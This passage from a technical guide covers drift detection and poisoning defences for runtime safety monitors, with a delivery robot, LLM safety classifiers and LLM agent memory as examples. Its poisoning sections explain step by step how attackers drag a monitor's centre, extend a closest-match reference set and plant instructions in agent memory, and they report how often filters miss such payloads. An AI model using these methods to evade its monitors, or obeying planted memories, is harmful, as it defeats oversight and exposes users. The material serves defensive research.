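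A long quiet period causes another delay. With the fixed bet in the table's example, each ordinary scene would typically shrink the wealth to about 74% of its previous value. After 100 ordinary scenes, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ would remain, and the gambler would need about 52 strange scenes to get back to 1. Shaer and colleagues adjust their bets and skip very small ones, which reduces the loss but doesn't remove it.

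The method that Liu and colleagues published in October 2026 divides the starting wealth among many gamblers, one for each possible starting scene. Each gambler bets nothing until its starting scene, so the one who starts just after the change has lost nothing. The shares shrink slowly for later starts, and the gambler who starts at scene 4,001 receives about 2.5 millionths of the total. If that gambler's wealth grew by a factor of 1.8 per scene, it would reach 20 within about 27 scenes. Each gambler also blends all possible constant bets, giving more weight to those that have done well, so the engineer only has to choose α and δ.

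In their main image test, Liu and colleagues showed a classifier up to 8,000 clean photographs followed by badly corrupted ones, with 1,000 photographs in the frozen set. After 8,000 clean photographs, the new method raised the alarm after a median of 51 corrupted ones, compared with 245 for the method of Shaer and colleagues. The new method caught 82% of the changes within 100 photographs, while the older methods caught none that quickly. This advantage depends on how many clean photographs come first, and after only 125, the older methods were faster.

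Some of the remaining delay is unavoidable. Liu and colleagues prove that if a detector limits the chance of *ever* giving a false alarm, its delay must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the quiet period. An engineer who can tolerate occasional false drift alarms can control the average time between them instead. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) describes such a detector, which gives every new gambler a full unit of wealth. If it is set to average at least 10,000 scenes before a false alarm, the chance of one in the first 500 is at most 5%. Because the detector uses a growing pool, it still responds poorly to very early changes.

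The taxed bets also miss changes that leave the average rank at 0.5. If half the building becomes emptier and the other half more crowded, low and high novelty scores can cancel out. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, add a bet on how far ranks lie from the middle. They replace the tax with an exact calculation. The *n* frozen scores leave *n* + 1 gaps into which a new score can fall. If a gap has already received *N* of the *t* − 1 earlier new scores, the next one falls there with probability

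$$\frac{1+N}{n+t}$$

Kuang and Xia's added bet detected symmetric changes that Shaer and colleagues' method almost never caught. Kuang and Xia also prove that a frozen reference set of fixed size limits the power of every method that makes no assumption about the data's distribution, so better betting can't fully replace a larger set.

### Adapting to harmless changes

All these tests can raise an alarm over a harmless change. WATCH, the system by Prinster and colleagues, is designed to adapt to mild changes and raise an alarm only when it can't. It runs two martingales. One tests whether the inputs have changed, using a nearest-neighbour novelty score. The other tests the size of the model's errors, so it needs the correct answer for each case. For the delivery robot, those answers would have to come from outcomes or reviews.

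When the first martingale crosses a set level, WATCH trains a small classifier to distinguish recent inputs from old ones. It uses the classifier to estimate how much more or less common each kind of input has become, then weights the old examples to match.

Suppose ten old examples include eight daytime deliveries with errors below 0.1 and two night deliveries with errors of 0.2 and 0.3. A new night delivery has an error of 0.25. Two of the 11 errors, including the new one, are at least that large, so the p-value is 2/11, or 0.18. If night deliveries have risen from 20% to 50% of all deliveries, each one gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each daytime delivery gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The two largest errors then have a combined weight of 5 out of a total of 12.5, so the weighted p-value is 0.40, which is little evidence of a problem.

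In one experiment, Prinster and colleagues shifted data from a medical spending survey towards cases that the model could predict well. The model's prediction ranges still contained the right answer at least 90% of the time, as intended. The standard martingale raised an alarm anyway, but WATCH adapted to the shift and did not.

Another test compared WATCH with the standard method on brightened photographs. With mild brightening and more than half the images untouched, only the standard method raised an alarm. At a middle level, with 40% untouched, WATCH's wealth moved but stayed below the alarm level. At the strongest level, with 30% untouched, WATCH raised an alarm too. When the relation between inputs and correct answers changed, WATCH needed 116 to 190 cases on average to detect the change in three data sets, compared with 537 to 803 for an earlier method that tracked the error rate directly.

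Weighting works only if the old examples include cases like the new ones. If the robot has never delivered at night, it has no night deliveries to weight. Weighting also can't help when the correct answer for the same input has changed, as when vans start using a loading bay that used to be safe to cross. The two martingales help distinguish these cases. If both have risen, the inputs have probably moved too far from the old examples. If only the error martingale has risen, the correct answers have probably changed.

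### When the adaptation fails without warning

Leong tested a similar kind of weighting on four safety classifiers, which judge whether text sent to a language model is harmful, and it failed for three of them. Their embeddings had 768 to 4,096 numbers each. With so many numbers, the program meant to compare old and new prompts separated them perfectly. It therefore gave every old example the same minimum weight, which is equivalent to no weighting.

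Effective sample size, the usual check on the weighting, was misleading. It measures how evenly the weights are spread, and a low value normally means that a few examples dominate. Here it was about 300 out of 300, the best possible value, because the weighting had done nothing. For Llama Guard, one of the classifiers, the prediction sets contained the correct label for only 56% of jailbreak prompts, against a target of 90%. Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers raised this to 88.5%, but the failure returned at 128 numbers. Leong measured this recovery on only one kind of change, so the compression may not work on others.

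Detecting the change was easier. Leong used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare the latest 100 or 200 classifier scores with a frozen sample. Each of the 800 runs had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones. The monitor raised an alarm in every run. In 86.8% of runs, it raised no alarm before the change and none on a matching stream without a change. When it used the latest 100 scores, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the change on average. Most of the changed prompts were harmful, so the change was unusually clear, and the test didn't measure lost accuracy.

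One classifier's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when harmless traffic included code, creative writing and long conversations. Resetting the threshold on a representative sample lowered the rate to 2.6%. A robot's drift test likewise needs ordinary scenes from every floor and shift before an alarm is good evidence of drift.

Detecting slow changes requires a different statistic. In a simulation, the window method reliably detected changed prompts only once they made up 20% of traffic. CUSUM, which keeps a running total of small deviations, detected them at 4% but took about 930 prompts. Its false-alarm rate on mixed traffic is unclear, because one run gave 6.6% and another gave nearly 100%.

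### When the agent's memory changes its behaviour

Growth in its stored experience can make a language-model agent less safe, even when its inputs, weights and monitor stay the same. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues studied this without an attacker in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026). In one of their examples, a medical assistant retrieves one patient's records while answering another patient with the same illness.

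Counting violations over time doesn't isolate the effect of memory. When the researchers ran an email agent on a mailbox from the energy company Enron, violations accumulated both with and without memory because the emails became more sensitive as the company neared collapse. So they saved a copy of the memory after every 200 interactions and tested the agent with each copy on the same 40 requests, without adding the results to memory. They attributed a violation to memory only if the agent behaved safely without it and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item.

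In two simulated offices, the rate of such violations typically rose as memory grew. It reached about 30% to 50% for systems that searched their whole history, but stayed at roughly 10% to 20% for one that favored recent items. The researchers had chosen requests likely to cause trouble, so these rates don't predict how often violations would occur in an office. Shuffling the history preserved most of the upward trend, which suggests the amount stored matters more than the order.

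The team also tested agents that use a developer's files and tools. They added up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated notes to the agents' memory and checked whether the agents exposed planted passwords. Violations rose in all seven combinations of model and software, and no agent flagged the problem. A monitor that scores only the incoming request would miss this change, so the engineer should treat a growing memory like a software update and replay fixed tests against it.

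A check before the agent answers could also help. The researchers built a monitor that compares the people and details in a request with those in the retrieved items. It caught 97% to 98% of the violations in the two offices, but it also raised many false alarms.

### Measures to track

Fixed tests and saved copies also work for a reference set. Calculating four measures each week would show most of the changes described here.

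The alarm rate is the easiest sign of drift to calculate. It may fall because the reference set now covers safe situations it used to lack, or because it now covers hazards, so the engineer should check it alongside the miss rate from random audits.

An engineer can use recordings to sample the accepted region, since its volume cannot be measured directly in hundreds of dimensions. The engineer can replay 100 harmless scenes and 100 hazards that the first version of the monitor stopped, then count how many of each the current version accepts. Updating is meant to make the monitor accept more of the harmless scenes, but any hazard it now accepts is a new miss.

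For each new entry, the log should also record the distance to the closest *original* entry. In the corridor with the boxes, this distance would keep growing while the distance to the closest current entry stayed the same.

The last measure is the age of the entries that accepted scenes match. For every accepted scene, the monitor can log when a reviewer approved the closest match and which embedding version produced that entry. If many acceptances in the loading bay depend on approvals from before the vans arrived, reviewers should look at those entries again. Age alone doesn't make an entry wrong, however, and an entry from last year's fire drill may be the only example of its kind.

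## Limiting deliberate poisoning of the reference set

Someone could also fill the corridor with boxes slowly on purpose, to change what the monitor treats as familiar. Researchers call this poisoning. Suppose a thief wants the delivery robot to carry its parcels out through the loading bay, where the monitor stops it because no stored scene resembles an open bay door. The thief can't edit the reference set, but he may be able to arrange scenes along the robot's route that the monitor or a supervisor then adds, until the open door looks familiar.

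### What an attacker can see and supply

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, assume an attacker who knows the detection method and all its training data. The attacker can add data but can't change or delete what is already stored. This assumption is sensible for a robot in a public lobby, because any visitor can watch which scenes stop it.

The attacker's share of the data also matters, and the engineer should calculate it from only the cases that could enter the reference set. A visitor who arranges 60 scenes supplies 0.15% of the 40,000 that the robot logs in a month. But if only the month's 400 alarms go to a reviewer, and the visitor caused 60 of them, his share is 15%. He can also influence the reviewer by making each scene look harmless or by causing so many alarms that the reviewer stops looking closely.

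Attackers can target language-model agents by email. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) distinguishes outsiders, who have only public information, from colleagues and contractors, who know names and projects and can write more convincing messages. Neither group can access the agent's memory directly, but both can send emails that the agent may store there. An attacker who could edit the memory directly wouldn't need email, and the defence against that is ordinary access control.

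### Dragging an average

Kloft and Laskov analysed a monitor that keeps only the average of $n$ normal examples, called the centre $c$. It raises an alarm when an input lies farther than $r$ from the centre. After accepting an input $x$, it updates the centre:

$$c' = c+\frac{1}{n}(x-c)$$

To get a chosen hazard accepted, the attacker has to move the centre towards it. The best input lies on the line from the centre to the hazard, at distance exactly $r$ from the centre, and each input sent there moves the centre by $r/n$. The monitor would reject anything farther away, and anything closer would move the centre less.

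If the monitor averages everything it has ever accepted, $n$ keeps growing and each pull is weaker than the last. After $i$ attack points, the centre has moved by $D_i$ times the radius, where

$$D_i=\sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k}\le\ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad i\ge n\left(e^{D_i}-1\right)$$

With $n$ = 1,000, moving the centre by $3r$ therefore takes about 1,000 × (20.1 − 1), or 19,100 points.

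A sliding window keeps 1,000 examples by dropping one whenever it adds one. If it drops a random example, the removal doesn't move the centre on average, so each attack point still moves the centre by $r/1{,}000$. The attacker then needs only 3,000 points.

Dropping the oldest example is a weaker defence, although Kloft and Laskov treat it as essentially equivalent. The oldest examples lie behind the moving centre, so dropping them adds to the attacker's pull on it, and the same calculation gives about 1,700 points. Dropping the stored example closest to the new one preserves variety, but in Kloft and Laskov's simulations it slowed the attack only when the data had few dimensions, not when it had many.

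The growing average is hard to poison because each new observation barely changes it, so it would be just as slow to adjust to new lamps in the building.

### Limits on traffic and false alarms

Those figures assume that the attacker supplies every input. If the attacker supplies only a share $\nu$, ordinary inputs pull the centre back towards its starting point. The two pulls balance when $\nu=(1-\nu)D$, so the expected displacement never exceeds

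$$D=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most 0.053 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. Moving it three radii would require control of 75% of the traffic.

Ordinary inputs can pull the centre back only if the monitor accepts them. As the centre moves, some of them fall outside the radius and raise false alarms, which makes the attack easier. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cap. If the false-alarm rate exceeds α, the monitor returns to an earlier safe state and stops updating for a while. The limit on expected displacement becomes

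$$D\le\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

With ν at 5% and α at 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, only slightly above the earlier figure.

The researchers tested these limits on 2,950 ordinary web requests recorded at a research institute and 20 kinds of attack on web servers. The attacks lay close to normal traffic, 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the boundary. An attacker who controlled all the traffic succeeded after replacing no more than 35% of the original number of examples. The formula predicted that an attacker with limited control would need to supply 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the kind of attack. For one kind with a predicted share of 15.2%, a simulated attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. Supplying 15% of the traffic would take many requests on a busy website but might take very few on a quiet one.

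### Stepping outward from the closest entry

When a monitor judges a situation by its closest match in the reference set, an attacker can gradually extend the edge of the set by adding entries that each lie slightly beyond the last. Shifting the set's centre isn't a possible attack here, because the monitor doesn't use a centre.

Suppose the monitor stores every scene it accepts, starting with the same five points at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (2,1) and a threshold of 1. It accepts and stores a scene at (3,1), which is exactly 1 away from (2,1). It can then accept and store (4,1), (5,1), (6,1) and (7,1) in turn. After these five additions, the monitor accepts a scene at (8,1), which is 6 away from the original set.

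In general, $k$ additions let the monitor accept scenes up to $(k+1)\tau$ from the original set, where $\tau$ is the threshold. This limit is the same even if the set holds a million corridor scenes, because each score depends only on the closest entry.

The limits that protect an average don't help here. Ordinary scenes can't move the edge back, so a tiny share of the traffic is enough. Five scenes make up only 1/8,000 of the robot's monthly total. A cap on false alarms never takes effect, because a new entry can't raise any score. The novelty gate described earlier skips near-copies, but it lets the chain through because each step is as novel as the threshold allows.

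Some conditions do break the chain or slow it down:

- **The monitor doesn't store scenes on its own score.** The attacker then needs a mistaken approval for each step. But an approved alarm comes from beyond the threshold, so one bad approval can extend the edge farther than one automatic addition.
- **Each candidate must lie within a distance $L$ of an original entry.** Acceptance then can't extend more than $L+\tau$ from the original set, however many scenes the attacker supplies.
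- **The score uses the fifth-closest entry instead of the closest.** The attacker then needs about five near-copies at each step, which multiplies the work but doesn't prevent the attack.
- **The attacker can't produce the intermediate scenes.** He controls objects in a lobby, not the numbers in an embedding, and a scene that lands in the right place may be hard to arrange.

### Face recognition and network monitors

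*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) compared the two kinds of matching in face recognition systems that add each accepted image to the user's stored template. The simulated attacker presented a series of altered images, each slightly more like the attacker and less like the victim than the last. The attack succeeded when the system accepted more than half of the attacker's unaltered photographs.

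The table gives success rates over 1,000 pairs of attacker and victim, as ranges across three neural networks. Each template began with ten images.

| How the system matches a face | After 1 added image | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest stored image | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| Average of stored images | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Average that favours recent images | 6–12% | 55–86% | 95–100% |

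Comparing against the closest match was by far the easiest method to poison, as expected from the chain. Giving recent images more weight made the average easier to move, much as a sliding window does. However, the templates were small, and an average over thousands of images would take far longer to poison.

The attacker in these tests knew which embedding network the system used and had one photograph of the victim. When the attacker had to prepare the images with a different network, the success rate after ten attempts fell to around 15%, mostly because the system rejected the images. Hiding the embedding network therefore helps but does not stop every attack.

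The victims would have noticed little, because the system accepted their own faces almost as often as before. Earlier attacks were more conspicuous. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues had shown that gradual poisoning could mislead a simple face recognition system that updates itself. *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013) extended the attack to systems with several templates per person and to attackers with less knowledge. According to Lovisotto and colleagues, this later attack made the system reject more than 40% of the victim's own images after five additions, partly because the system discarded old images as it added new ones.

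Slow attacks work on network monitors too. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied a detector that learns the main patterns of variation in a network's traffic from the previous week. It normally missed 4% of the simulated attacks that flood a network with traffic. When the attacker added irregular traffic during the training week, raising the average volume on the affected links by 10%, the detector missed 24%. When the attacker raised the volume by 5% a week for three weeks, the chance of evasion reached 50%. A rule that flags only large weekly changes could easily miss such a gradual increase.

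A follow-up paper, *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), presents a defence that learns the traffic patterns with a more robust statistical method and held up much better under poisoning. A closest-match monitor has no such protection, because a single extreme entry can decide a score.

### Poisoned agent memories

Attackers can easily plant content in the memory of language-model agents that save notes from emails, websites and documents. Torres and colleagues tested 16 scenarios in which a message contained false information or a harmful instruction. Across five memory systems and four language models, the agents stored this content about 98% of the time. When the user later made an ordinary request, the stored content changed the agent's behaviour in about 60% of cases.

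Agents that store less are harder to poison. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,240 test cases run on two agents with the same language model. Planted content entered memory 34% of the time in OpenClaw, which is more selective about what it saves, and 67% of the time in HERMES. The gap was widest for false statements written as plausible facts, which OpenClaw stored 8% of the time and HERMES 65%.

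Filters that look for suspicious instructions miss much of this material. Dash and colleagues tested PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find planted instructions. It caught 84% of attacks with obvious signs, such as explicit commands, but only 43% of those that resembled legitimate content. Torres and colleagues found that it caught 85% of payloads written as orders and 6% of those written as facts or polite requests. A robot's monitor has the same difficulty with a scene that an attacker has arranged to look ordinary.

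A long harmless history weakens a planted memory but doesn't make it safe. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one piece of text in each run and tracked its effects on later tasks. When memory started empty and all tasks were of the same kind, text optimised for each memory system affected 9% to 46% of later tasks across systems. When the tasks were mixed and memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, the share fell to between 0% and 5%, but in the worst system 45% of runs still contained at least one affected task.

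The planted text also spread. In the runs with optimised text and one kind of task, the memory system retrieved planted content for some later tasks. For 37% to 63% of those tasks, this included content that the system had created or rewritten after the original attack. Deleting the first bad entry would have left those copies in place.

These success rates don't carry over directly to a runtime monitor, because an agent may follow an instruction it finds in memory, while a monitor only compares the current situation with stored ones. But the studies show how easily outsiders can get material into a store that accepts whatever the agent encounters.

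### Independent review

The most direct defence is a reviewer whom the attacker can't impersonate, choose or exhaust. Some face recognition systems work this way. According to Lovisotto and colleagues, Windows Hello asks for a PIN or password before it updates a template, so looking like the user isn't enough to change it.

A hurried reviewer offers less protection. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused a clearly dangerous command 13.6% of the time. If a supervisor caught each step of a five-step chain at that rate, and the steps were independent, all five would pass 48% of the time (0.864⁵). The real figure could be higher, because each step looks less dangerous than those commands did. The reviewer should therefore see the new scene beside the closest *original* entry. Comparing a blocked corridor with the original empty one makes the obstruction obvious, even if the scene has only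 one more box than the version approved last week.

A language model can also do this review. Torres and colleagues built a defence that checks each memory before saving it and again before using it. With the strictest settings, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded on average with three of the language models, and 20% with Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest. The agents' answers became slightly less accurate. The researchers didn't test attackers who knew about the defence, who would probably succeed more often. Human review takes supervisors' time, and automated review adds model calls whenever the agent saves or retrieves a memory.

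### Caps on each source

An engineer can limit how many entries any one source may add to the reference set. Kloft and Laskov's formula directly supports this limit when the monitor compares new inputs with the set's average. If the monitor looks for the closest match instead, the limit has to be a small number of entries rather than a percentage, because five additions may be enough to poison the set.

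Deciding what counts as a source is the hard part. An attacker can easily create new email addresses, so a cap per address does little to protect an agent. A robot's location is harder to fake. With a cap of two additions per month for the loading bay, the thief would need three months to add five scenes there. A legitimate renovation would exceed the cap at once, and the robot would keep stopping until someone raised the cap. Patient attackers can stay under any monthly cap, so the engineer also needs a limit on the total change.

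### A limit on distance from a frozen reserve

The engineer can enforce that limit with the frozen reserve described earlier, by refusing any addition farther than $L$ from the reserve. This check takes little compute and stops the chain of additions no matter how slowly the attacker proceeds.

But the limit also blocks large, harmless changes. Lovisotto and colleagues found that photographs of a user with a moustache could form a cluster away from the user's other images, so a fixed boundary might reject them. The striped mat was 0.30 from the original set, so admitting it requires $L$ to be at least 0.30. With a threshold of 0.20, an attacker could then get inputs accepted up to 0.50 from the original set. The puddle, which scored 0.34 before anyone stored the mat, is well within that range.

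### Delayed admission

Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data, for example for 24 hours, and updating only once there is enough to measure the false-alarm rate. Delay also slows the chain in a closest-match set that stores accepted scenes. If the monitor compares new scenes only with active entries, (4,1) can't qualify until (3,1) is active, so with weekly updates the five-step chain takes five weeks.

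Delay also lets the engineer examine the additions together. Lovisotto and colleagues check whether successive additions lie in the same direction from the user's average image, as steps towards an attacker's face would. Their check detected more than 99% of attacks by the second added image. When set to miss attacks at the same rate as it flagged legitimate updates, it flagged about 5% to 8% of legitimate updates, and 11% to 15% when the user wore glasses. New lamps could cause similar false alarms by shifting every scene the same way. The simulated attackers did not try to avoid the check.

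The drawback of waiting is that the robot keeps stopping at the mat until the next update, even though the supervisor has already approved it.

### Provenance records

A provenance record adds each entry's source, and its closest match when it was admitted, to the review log described earlier. If an investigator later finds that (3,1) was planted, they can use these records to trace (4,1) and the rest of the chain back to it. For agent memories, the record also has to link each summary or rewritten note to its sources, because *MemoryDojo* found so many later copies.

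Dash and colleagues recommend using such records before an entry can do harm, for example by quarantining material from untrusted sources. Otherwise, the records help only after someone becomes suspicious, when engineers can use them to identify which entries to withdraw. The records take up little storage, but it takes discipline to record every addition, including the ones that engineers make by hand during an urgent repair.

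### Hazards that no addition may clear

The engineer can also keep a list of known hazards and have the program refuse any entry that would make the monitor accept one of them. With a threshold of 1 and a listed hazard at (4,1.8), the program allows an entry at (3,1), which is 1.28 away from the hazard, but refuses one at (4,1), which is 0.80 away. This check applies even when a reviewer has approved the scene, so it also catches honest mistakes.

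It protects only the hazards on the list. An attacker who wants to reach (8,1) can go around (4,1.8) with six additions instead of five. The list therefore has to include the thief's open bay door, seen from several angles and in several lighting conditions.

The list also preserves some false alarms. The harmless scene at (4.5,1.5) is 0.58 from the listed hazard, so the program will never store it at this threshold. In the delivery robot's building, the dry mat is 0.12 from the puddle and the threshold is 0.20, so the program would not store the mat either. To allow it, the engineer would have to give the puddle's entry a smaller radius, as suggested earlier.

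## Testing, releasing and withdrawing an updated reference set

If the engineer makes the puddle's radius too small, the robot may drive into the next puddle. Removing an entry, moving the threshold or replacing the embedding network can also change which scenes the monitor accepts. An engineer can treat every such change as a software release:

1. Freeze a candidate. Copy the current set, make the week's changes in the copy, then allow no further edits.
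2. Test the candidate on recorded cases that played no part in building it.
3. Run it in shadow, where it scores live scenes beside the current version but can't stop or release the robot.
4. Release it in part, for example on one robot or one floor.
5. Compare its alarms and audit results with limits set before the release.
6. Release it everywhere, and keep the previous version ready to restore.

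*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar sequence on a simulated robot arm, upgrading the arm's skills instead of a reference set. When each upgrade was installed directly, the arm completed 72.9% of its tasks, but the rate of unsafe activations reached 60% by the sixth and last round. With staged release, the arm completed 67.4% of its tasks and had no unsafe activations. About 40% of the faults in the upgrades passed sandbox tests and appeared only in shadow. When behaviour drifted after activation, restoring the old version worked in 79.8% of cases. Restoring the old version should work more often for a reference set, because a reference set is only a file.

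### Why new entries can't test themselves

If the engineer replays Monday's recording after storing the mat, the recording matches its own stored entry and scores 0. It would also score 0 if the supervisor had mistakenly approved an open lift shaft. The replay shows only that the program saved the entry correctly.

The factory study by Abbas and colleagues shows how misleading such a test can be. When they measured AUROC for toothbrushes on the photographs available for correction, it was 1.000 in all 20 splits. Held-out AUROC averaged 0.972, however, and in the worst split the corrections lowered it by 0.028.

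For six other products, AUROC on the correctable photographs rose while held-out AUROC stayed flat or fell. An engineer who saw only the AUROC on the correctable photographs would have released all six updates.

The researchers also set the threshold without using the held-out photographs, and left the splits they had used for exploratory work out of the final results. A robot's engineer should hold out whole days or routes, as when setting the threshold, because testing on the next video frame is almost the same as matching a frame to itself.

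### Three test sets

Testers can measure false alarms by running the monitor on safe cases. These should be a random sample of scenes that reviewers have approved but nobody has added to the reference set, and they should be recent enough to include changes such as new lamps.

To measure misses, the engineer tests the candidate set on recordings of known hazards that aren't on the protected list. The program already refuses any entry that would clear a protected hazard, so the candidate set would automatically pass a test on those.

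Near neighbours of the new entries show how far each approval has spread. If the monitor uses only the closest match, the new score of a scene $x$ is

$$s_{\text{new}}(x)=\min\bigl(s_{\text{old}}(x),\ \text{distance from }x\text{ to the closest new entry}\bigr)$$

If the threshold stays fixed, adding entries can therefore change the verdict only for scenes that previously raised an alarm and lie within the threshold distance of a new entry. A program can search the log for every such scene. In the five-point example, adding (4,1) changes the verdicts at (4.5,1.5) and (4,1.8). If the log contains both scenes, a reviewer sees the hazard before the release.

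If the log contains no hazards near a new entry, the engineer has to stage some, for example by pouring water on the mat or folding up its edge, and record each from several angles.

A monitor that averages several neighbours needs a test of the whole candidate set, because several new entries together can lower a score below the threshold even when one alone would not. With five neighbours, storing the mat once lowered its score from 0.30 to 0.24, still above the threshold of 0.20. Storing two near-copies would lower it to (0 + 0 + 3 × 0.30)/5 = 0.18, and the robot would cross.

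### How many hazards to test

Suppose the candidate catches all 300 hazards in the test. As with the crossings of the wet patch, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is the rate $p$ at which a run of successes this long would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx0.0099$$

The engineer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most about 1% of such hazards. With no misses, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of hazards tested, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 hazards. A single miss among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. Even 1% may be too high, because if the robot meets 200 hazards a month, as in the earlier audit example, the monitor would miss two of them.

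The hazards must be independent. Three hundred frames showing 30 puddles may provide little more evidence than 30 tests, which would give a bound of 9.5%. The bound applies only to hazards like those in the test, and staged puddles may be easier to recognise than real ones.

Repeated testing makes a pass weaker evidence of a low miss rate. Suppose every monthly candidate misses slightly more than 1% of hazards. Each has nearly a 5% chance of passing a test on 300 fresh hazards, so the chance that at least one passes within a year is about 45%. Reusing the same hazards is even riskier, because the engineer learns which ones cause failures and can adjust the reference set until it passes. The release record should include failed attempts, and the engineer should regularly add new hazards to the test.

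### An acceptance gate in practice

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes a complete repair loop with an acceptance gate. The loop maintains Llama Guard 3, a classifier that labels exchanges with a language model as safe or unsafe. Two small statistical models called probes, one for each label, use the classifier's internal state to estimate the chance that its label is wrong. If this estimate exceeds one half, the system reverses the label.

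The same estimates supply a drift alarm. When it goes off, the loop works as follows:

1. A judge labels 300 new exchanges, drawn from the mix of traffic at the time of the alarm.
2. The program refits the probes, using some of the labels for training and the rest for calibration.
3. It tests the new probes on a gate of 300 other labelled exchanges.
4. It accepts them if recall, the share of unsafe exchanges caught, is at most five percentage points below its level before the drift. Over-blocking, the share of safe exchanges blocked, must also be at most five points above its earlier level.
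5. If the probes fail, the judge labels another 300 exchanges and the program tries again. After four failed attempts, the loop stops and calls for fine-tuning of the classifier.

The loop updates small trained models as well as data, so its results don't measure how well editing a reference set works. The judge was a language model, GPT-5-Nano. But an engineer could use the same kind of gate for a reference set.

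Sandoval and Topcu simulated 100 episodes of drift, gradually adding one of ten kinds of harmful material to the traffic in each. The loop repaired 79 of them, 64 on the first attempt, and escalated the other 21. An episode took a median of 600 labels, including those used in the gate. When the loop could use every available label, it repaired 87.

A repair here means only that the new probes passed the gate. On the same exchanges, the new probes had higher recall than the old ones in 44 of the 79 repairs, equal recall in 27 and lower recall in 8. The engineer should therefore score the current version alongside each candidate to judge whether the update is worth releasing.

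Sandoval and Topcu used fine-tuning in one episode, after refitted probes had repeatedly failed. The gate in that episode was small, with only 47 unsafe exchanges out of 300, so each missed unsafe exchange lowered recall by 2.1 points. Refitted probes passed a larger test with 573 unsafe exchanges without fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning may have been unnecessary. Fine-tuning alone raised recall by 6.3 points but blocked too many safe exchanges in four of five runs. Refitting the probes afterwards corrected this.

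Over successive episodes, each accepted score becomes the standard for the next update, so recall could fall from 81% to 61% over four updates that are each within the five-point tolerance. Sandoval and Topcu ran five such chains, and the longest reached four repairs. By then, more than half of the monitor's reference traffic was attack material. Two chains ended because a new attack no longer triggered the alarm. To prevent this decline, the engineer can compare every candidate with the first approved version as well as the latest one.

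### Running the candidate beside the current version

Shadow running a reference set takes little extra work. The monitor already computes an embedding for each scene, so it only needs a second search. If the candidate set only adds entries and keeps the threshold, its results can differ from the current set's only at scenes where the current set raises an alarm. The robot already stops at these scenes for the supervisor to judge, so the program can compare her verdicts with the candidate's results without extra reviews.

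The robot still stops during a shadow test, so the test can't show what would happen if it drove on. For example, a wheel might catch on the edge of the mat. A partial release can reveal such problems, ideally with a supervisor watching. During this release, the old version can run in shadow and identify the scenes where it would have stopped the robot, so that reviewers can check those first.

A partial release would contain too few hazards to replace the hazard test. A tenth of the robot's monthly traffic would contain about 20 of the 200 hazards. Even if reviewers found all 20 and the candidate had caught every one, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 14%.

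The engineer should decide before the trial what will end it. A sensible rule is to withdraw the candidate if it accepts any hazard that the old version would have stopped. New entries should wait until the tests are done, but urgent removals often don't have to. With closest-match scoring and a fixed threshold, removing entries can only add alarms, so entries can safely be removed at once wherever stopping is safe.

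### Versions and rollback

Each release needs a version number and a file that nobody can edit afterwards. The file should contain the entries, their radii, the threshold, the scoring rule, the version of the embedding network and the test results.

Engineers have to release and withdraw a reference set and its threshold together. Suppose an engineer adds (4,1) to the five-point set and raises the threshold from 1 to 2, but later removes (4,1) and forgets to lower the threshold. The monitor will still accept the scene at (4,1), because it is exactly 2 away from (2,1).

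Restoring the previous version is the fastest remedy, but it also removes any good entries added since. If the errors came from one source, such as a supervisor who approved everything at the end of her shifts, the engineer may want to withdraw only the entries from that source.

Deleting an unreliable reviewer's entries from the current set isn't enough, because they also affected what else the program stored. Suppose she approved a mat on Monday and a careful colleague approved it on Tuesday, but the program skipped Tuesday's case as a near-copy. Deleting Monday's entry would remove the mat altogether, although the colleague's approval is still good. The unreliable reviewer's entries may also have pushed older ones out of a full set.

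The engineer should instead return to the last version from before her first approval and replay the log without her verdicts. The program repeats every novelty check, removal and threshold calculation, and produces a new candidate for testing. Meanwhile, the robot can use the older version, as long as no one has since withdrawn any of its entries for another reason. If the log records the closest match for each accepted scene, the engineer can also list the scenes the monitor accepted because of her entries and have someone check them for harm.

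If the embedding network changes, the engineer has to rebuild the whole reference set. This means recomputing every entry from its raw input, dropping entries whose raw input is missing, and resetting the threshold, the radii and the limit for near-copies. Every distance may have changed, so verdicts can change even for inputs far from any new entry, and the engineer has to run all three test sets in full. Reverting the update later requires the old network as well as the old set, so the engineer has to keep both.

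Smaller software changes, such as a new routine for resizing images, can also alter embeddings. A simple check is to recompute a few stored embeddings and compare them with the saved values. When Sandoval and Topcu did this for two classifiers, the cosine similarity was above 0.9999.

### What European law requires

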